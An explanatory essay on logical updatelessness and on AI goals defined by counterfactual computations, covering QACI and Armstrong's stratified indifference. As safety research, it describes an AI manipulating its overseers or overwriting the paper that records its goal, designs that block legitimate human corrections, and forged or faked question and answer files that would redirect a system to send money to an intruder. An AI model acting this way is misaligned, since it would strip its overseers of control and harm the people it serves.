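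Demski concludes more generally that an agent inside a decision problem can recover something like the video-game player's function from actions to results by returning to an earlier state of ignorance. But it gets a different function for each amount of computing power, and there is no special reason to consider any one of them correct. At the troll's bridge, none of them helps for long, because the first stage has to get longer as the inductor runs longer, and eventually the agent finds the proof that crossing is disastrous.

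In an earlier proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski judges a strategy by its average payoff over a sequence of problems. If the sequence has one mugging for each digit of π, paying averages roughly $4,950, because about half the digits are odd. If it includes only the even digits, paying averages −$100. An agent facing the 10,000th digit is in the same situation either way, so the choice of sequence determines whether it pays. Demski notes that the sequence plays much the same role as a prior.

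### Stability against learning

The main argument for logical updatelessness is about whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of π and has to write a program that can. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if the predictor asks. Making it pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI will write a program that pays, even if the program can see that the digit is even as easily as it can see that 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that would refuse once it knew the digit was even therefore has a reason, before it knows, to replace itself with one that would pay.

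But nobody has proved that updateless agents would keep their own rule in general. Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) calls this a conjecture. A commenter argued that it is probably false, because the agent's later decision may be correlated with facts that its earlier decision was not, and the earlier agent would not want those correlations to influence the later decision. Demski replied that any such theorem needs assumptions, and that one could assume a decision has the same correlations whether the agent makes it now or commits to it in advance. The commenter doubted that this holds in practice, because a person who programs an AI to take some action probably resembles other people, while an AI making the same decision a thousand years later probably resembles other advanced AIs.

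The main argument against paying is that an agent may need to use the logical facts it learns. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that an agent loses something whether or not its decisions depend on a digit of π. It loses the ability to coordinate with the self that would have found a different digit if they do, and the ability to use the digit when it would be useful if they don't. An agent that knew it would need the digit only for a quiz show question could use it there and ignore it everywhere else, but agents can rarely foresee what they will need. The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned.

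Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is deciding which actions should depend on which facts. No rule can settle this for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

Those early beliefs can be dangerous in the game of chicken. A driver who waits to see what the other will do, and swerves if necessary, loses to one who has committed to driving straight. Just thinking about what the other driver will do can have the same effect, because it makes a driver's choice depend on the other's. Each driver may therefore want to commit before thinking any further, but if both do, they crash.

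*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 critique, objects that a logically updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. It is also unclear how early a state of knowledge the agent should choose its strategy from. Some updateless theorists think it should keep every commitment it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe.

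In the discussion of his 2024 post, Demski gives an example in which an updateless agent ignores what it learns about its own goals. The agent thinks that either puppies or rainbows matter, with equal probability, and it will find out which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. Making whichever turns out to matter averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50, so the agent does better by using what it learns. But suppose each possible set of values also cares, just as much, about what the agent would have made if the other had been correct. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows matter and 0 if puppies do, for an average of 100. Making whichever matters still averages 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter.

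Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to soften this by letting an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or reflects on what its prior should have been. Soto regards this as a way of finding safer commitments, but thinks the conflict between learning and coordination remains.

### Accepting computations but ignoring observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent be updateless about what it observes but accept whatever it calculates. It would pay in the version of the mugging where a coin lands tails, and refuse in the version where it has calculated that the digit is even. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problem that are likely to arise. The commenter accepted that it would lose money in logical muggings, but expected these to be rare.

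Soto raised three objections. The first is that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information, since an agent that reads a digit of π from a calculator learns a mathematical fact by observing a screen. Soto was willing to set this aside, and was more concerned that other agents might not follow the same rule and could exploit those that did. The third objection was to the commenter's suggestion that an agent expecting a logical mugging could bind itself in advance. Soto answered that the agent would have to do so before it had thought much about anything, and might bind itself badly. The commenter was content to lose some value in return for a rule that never punishes thinking. That seems reasonable unless situations like the mugging are common in bargaining, as Soto believes they are.

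*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* favours another compromise, called "Son of EDT". The agent uses everything it knows now, including mathematics, to choose a policy for the future. It would commit to paying for digits it hasn't yet calculated if it expected to meet the predictor, but it would make no commitment about a digit it already knew to be even. The critique concedes that such an agent might still make binding commitments in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing.

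### What is the agent paying for?

An agent that pays after seeing tails can think of itself as helping a version of itself that saw heads. Some people believe that such versions exist, and imagining one involves no contradiction. It is harder to say whom an agent helps by paying when the digit is 8, because no consistent world contains a version of it for which that digit is odd.

In recent discussions on the forum LessWrong, some participants have argued that theories like FDT make sense only with a metaphysical claim that their defenders seldom state, such as that the alternatives are real or that the agent may itself be part of the predictor's calculation. Without such a claim, they see no reason for an agent to accept a guaranteed loss if it never had a chance to commit beforehand.

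Others say no special metaphysics is needed. A poker player who follows the best overall strategy will sometimes fold a hand when raising would have earned more, and nobody concludes that the player believes in other worlds where the cards fell differently. One critic answered that people usually play poker many times, so a player has ordinary reasons to protect a reputation. A defender replied that game theorists would give the same advice for a single game against a stranger who will never return. The critic thought this advice would be wrong.

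A commenter on Nesov's post offered a reason for paying that doesn't require thinking that a mathematical truth could have been different. If the predictor works by altering a copy of the agent's code and running it, an agent that calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy. Paying costs $100 if it is the original, but wins the original $10,000 if it is the copy, because the digit is then really odd. If the agent thinks these equally likely, paying is worth $4,950 on average, the same as before it did the calculation.

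But this depends on how the predictor works. If she uses only a rough model of the agent, she makes no detailed copy that the agent could be. In the version with the $1 payment, she makes her forecast before anyone can calculate the digit, and she doesn't alter anyone's code. So an agent that later finds the digit to be even has no reason to doubt its arithmetic. If it pays, it does so only because paying was the better policy while the digit was unknown.

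## Can a goal be defined by what a computation would have answered?

Some proposals for controlling AI systems define the system's goal by what someone would have answered to a question they never received, much as an agent's winnings in the logical mugging depend on what it would have done if a digit had been different. It is hard to write down everything people want, and a system that asks them might manipulate them into giving a convenient answer. Under these proposals, the person finishes answering before the system is switched on, so the system can't manipulate them.

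### Replacing a question in the past

Tamsin Leake worked out one such proposal in detail, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). A computer generates a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and shows this "question" to a user. The user has a fixed time, such as a week, to send back another file, the "answer". The AI system starts only after that. Its goal is whatever the user would have written if the question had been a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded to the same length. The random data only marks a place in the world, since the same data is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance.

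A week is too short to work out what an AI should do, but the user's answer may be a formula that calls the same procedure again, with the user's notes as the new question. The next imagined user starts from those notes, and the chain can go on for as long as necessary.

In the mathematical version by Leake and Persson, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a hypothesis about the world, consisting of an initial state and rules that generate later states.
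2. Locate the question. This requires two programs, one that splits a state of the world into the question file and everything else, and one that puts a state back together from the same "everything else" and any file of equal length. Simpler and faster pairs of programs get more weight.
3. Use the second program to build a state that contains the new question.
4. Run the world forward from that state.
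5. Locate the answer in the same way, with the help of a signature attached to it.
6. Read the answer as a formula that scores the system's possible actions, and discard it if it isn't one. Combine the scores from all the hypotheses and locations.

The system then takes the action it expects to have the highest score.

Step 2 is the hardest to get right. Suppose the whole world is eight bits, 1011 1011, where the first four are the question on the computer's disk and the last four are the copy on its screen. One pair of programs reads the question from the disk and counts the screen as part of everything else. Inserting 0000 then gives 0000 1011, so a user still sees the old question on the screen. Another pair records only how the screen differs from the disk. Here there are no differences, so inserting 0000 gives 0000 0000, and the user sees the new question.

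Leake and Persson require that the first program, applied to the altered state, recover the inserted file and the same remainder. Both pairs pass this test, and the pair that gives the wrong result is simpler. But they also give more weight to altered states that share more of their past with the original. This should favour the second pair, because a computer that copies its disk to its screen normally produces matching copies.

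### What a learning program would have concluded

Stuart Armstrong's *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "increase human happiness". The system pursues whatever a program devoted purely to learning would have concluded that the instruction means, rather than deciding the meaning for itself.

A formal version appears in Armstrong (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Suppose people will choose one of two goals for the system, u or v, and the system could influence their choice. Armstrong picks a default policy, π₀, and has the system calculate

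P(u would have been chosen) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(people choose u | s, π₀).

Here h is everything the system has observed and done, and s is a possible initial state of the world. The system uses h to work out how the world probably started, then replays events from there with the default policy π₀ instead of its own. If π₀ is a policy of pure learning, the result is what the learner would have found.

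*Simplified explanation of stratification* illustrates the idea with a system whose goal people have written on a piece of paper. The system will read the paper in an hour, but it could overwrite it first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it thinks there is an 80% chance the written goal is u and a 20% chance it is v, and that it could score 4 by pursuing u if the goal is u, or 10 by pursuing v if the goal is v. If its goal is whatever is on the paper in an hour, it does best by writing v and pursuing it, which scores 10. If its goal is whatever would have been on the paper had the system done nothing, overwriting the paper doesn't help. Pursuing u is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and pursuing v is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it pursues u.

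The default policy can even be one nobody would want the system to carry out, such as taking people apart to learn what they prefer. If following that policy would have revealed that people object to being taken apart, the system leaves them alone and tries to infer by other means what else the policy would have revealed.

The same protection blocks some legitimate corrections. If people rewrite the paper because they see the system behaving badly, the change is a result of its behaviour, so it doesn't affect the system's goal. Armstrong therefore recommends a different method when people need real control over the system. *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* describes two further drawbacks. The imagined learner has to be good at learning, and must not change what people mean by their words or always settle on the simplest interpretation. It also has to extrapolate, because people don't know what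 "happiness" means in situations far from ordinary life.

A commenter preferred an approach by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which defines the goal by what people would say after thinking for a very long time. Armstrong replied that the two ideas are very similar but that the learner needs a less idealised set-up. The commenter still didn't see why a hypothetical learner's conclusions would be easier to predict than a person's.

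### Which of these goals need counterlogicals?

We can test a goal defined by what a computation would have answered by writing the goal as a program and asking what its supposition changes. If the supposition changes an input, we can run the program again with the new input, but if it changes only the output, it is a counterlogical.

| Supposition | What changes | Counterlogical? |
|---|---|---|
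| The world's state contained another question when the user opened the file | The state from which the calculation starts | No |
| The same initial state and deterministic laws had led to another question | Only the output | Yes |
| The system had followed a default policy | The policy, which is an input to the model of the world | No |
| The system's actual code had returned "do nothing" on its actual observations | Only the output | Yes |
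| A power cut had kept the system from starting | An event outside the system | No |

QACI as Leake and Persson define it passes the test. Locating a file involves no supposition, replacing it changes an input, and running the world forward is an ordinary, though enormous, calculation. QACI starts from an altered state in the middle of history, whether or not any earlier state could have led to it. It therefore doesn't have to suppose that the same beginning led to a different question, which would be a counterlogical in a deterministic world because the original question was bound to appear. Leake has also suggested that if the question came from a quantum process, replacing it might amount to finding another branch of the universe that produced different data.

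The data's randomness helps, because if the question had been a stretch of the digits of π, a user who checked would find that the new question didn't match. The designers would then have to falsify the user's arithmetic too, like the predictor in Nesov's mugging.

Whether Armstrong's design relies on a counterlogical depends on how we describe the default. "If the AI had done nothing" is a counterlogical if it refers to what the system's fixed code returns on its actual observations. *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests supposing instead that something had prevented anyone from turning the system on. The 2017 version avoids the counterlogical by treating the policy as an input. This works well unless the people simulated the system before deciding what to write. We would then have to choose whether to put the default policy into their simulation too, which is FDT's problem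 of recognising copies.

A designer has more freedom here than an agent in Newcomb's problem. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took both boxes, whereas a designer can stipulate which calculation defines the goal. But different stipulations produce different goals, even when they fit the same evidence. Suppose the paper is equally likely to have u or v written on it. In one model of the world, the people chose which to write before the system started. In another, they toss a coin afterwards. Both models predict the same observations whatever the system does, so the system could not tell them apart by experiment. After the system reads "u", it can infer under the first model that the initial state was one that leads to u, so Armstrong's formula gives u a probability of 1. Under the second model, the initial state carries no information about the coin toss, so the formula still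 gives 0.5. The designer therefore has to choose between the models.

Counterlogicals may also come up when the system chooses an action, because scoring an action it won't take requires saying what that action would have led to. In an earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake hopes to leave the choice of a decision theory to the imagined user, who would then have to solve the five-and-ten problem for the system.

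### A forged answer

No computer could calculate QACI's formula exactly. The rough sketch proposes approximating it with something like logical induction. The formula's value is a definite but unknown number, and estimating it doesn't require supposing anything false. But a designer might take a shortcut and ask a predictor, "Given that the question file contained this request, what does the answer file contain?"

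Suppose the predictor has seen the archived files. The question was random, and the user replied, "This is just noise, carry on." The predictor allows for a small chance that the archive is misleading. (The figures are again invented.)

- With probability 9 in a million, someone filed a readable request in place of the real question by mistake. The user really saw noise, and the answer file holds the reply to it.
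- With probability 1 in a million, an intruder forged both files. The forged answer scores actions by how much money they send to the intruder.
- A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the chance that the random generator produced exactly this request is 1 in 2 to the power of 8 billion.

As with f(3) = 10, conditioning favours explanations that involve error. Given that the file contains the request, the predictor is 90% sure of a filing mistake and 10% sure of a forgery, and gives practically no weight to the case the designer had in mind. The user's reply to the noise doesn't score actions, so step 6 discards it. The forged answer then has nearly all the remaining weight, and the system sends the intruder money. This can happen even if there was no intruder. Better archives wouldn't help, because chance would still be a far less likely explanation than either kind of error.

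If the designer defined the goal as the value of QACI's formula, the forged answer is a bad estimate of that value, and the system has a reason to look for a better one. If the designer instead defined the goal as whatever the conditioned predictor outputs, the forged answer is itself the goal, so the system has no reason to correct it.

Recomputing avoids the problem because it puts the request into the file without needing an explanation of how it got there. But an imagined user who found a polite request in a file of supposedly random data might still suspect a prank and send back a joke, which the system could then adopt. Leake therefore requires the user to understand the scheme beforehand and know to take a readable question seriously.

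Conditioning can also distort Armstrong's design. In an example from *Simplified explanation of stratification*, the system buys a lottery ticket and plans to write u on the paper if it wins and v if it loses. If it evaluates the plan by conditioning on u being written, it is certain to have won, so the plan looks excellent for u. If it instead uses what would have been written had it done nothing, the ticket keeps its usual odds. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong had attributed this flaw to a causal version of the method, but he removed the claim after a commenter pointed out that only the conditioning version has it.

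### Can the system find the right files?

One critic asked how QACI handles counterfactuals being underdefined. Leake answered that the formula might pick out the wrong thing, but would always pick out something. The critic was worried that it would pick out the wrong thing, and suggested that the system remain uncertain about which definition of the counterfactual is right and consider how people would want it to reason. Leake thought accurate reasoning would be enough. Leake seems right about the logic, since the formula needs no impossible supposition, but that doesn't make the formula any more likely to pick out the user.

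Leake expects some pairs of programs to produce garbage and hopes the correct pairs will outweigh them. His rough sketch limits how large a score any answer can give. Otherwise, a wrong location with 1% of the weight and a score of 1,000,000 would add 10,000 to the average and dominate it. Leake also suggests asking which of two actions is better, presenting them in both orders, and counting only consistent replies.

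Deliberate deception is a greater danger. A powerful AI elsewhere, or later in time, could fill its surroundings with fake questions and answers that are easy to find. One critic doubted that marking the place with complicated, personal data would stop distant civilisations from faking the whole scene, and Leake was not confident that it would. Leake and Persson's version is meant to guard against fakes by choosing the matching states that are closest in time, and by requiring the question to come before a second data file made before the system's launch. Someone in the imagined week could also build a dangerous AI that takes over the answer.

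Ordinary accidents also become more likely over a long chain of imagined weeks. If each week has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, perhaps because a truck hits the user, a chain of 1,000 weeks has about a 37% chance of avoiding failure. To reduce this risk, Leake would run many copies of each week with slightly different questions. With three independent copies, the chance that all three fail in a given week is one in a billion. But the next user must be able to tell which copies failed, and running more copies doesn't protect against a bad idea that persuades the user in every copy.

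The system would also have to act before it had a good estimate of the answer. Leake expects it to be careful, reasoning that the user would probably object to great damage whatever they would have answered. One critic replied that anyone who could build a system that reliably reasoned this way would already have solved most of the problem. Another feared it would be too cautious to do anything.

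Leake and Persson believed their formalisation of QACI had most of the critical details filled in, but it still contains placeholders. They list the properties the signature needs but do not construct one, and they leave open how to combine the scores. They also assume an AI that does its best to maximise whatever formula it is given, and building one is a separate unsolved problem. Leake thought researchers could partly test the method of locating files, but nobody seems to have published such a test.
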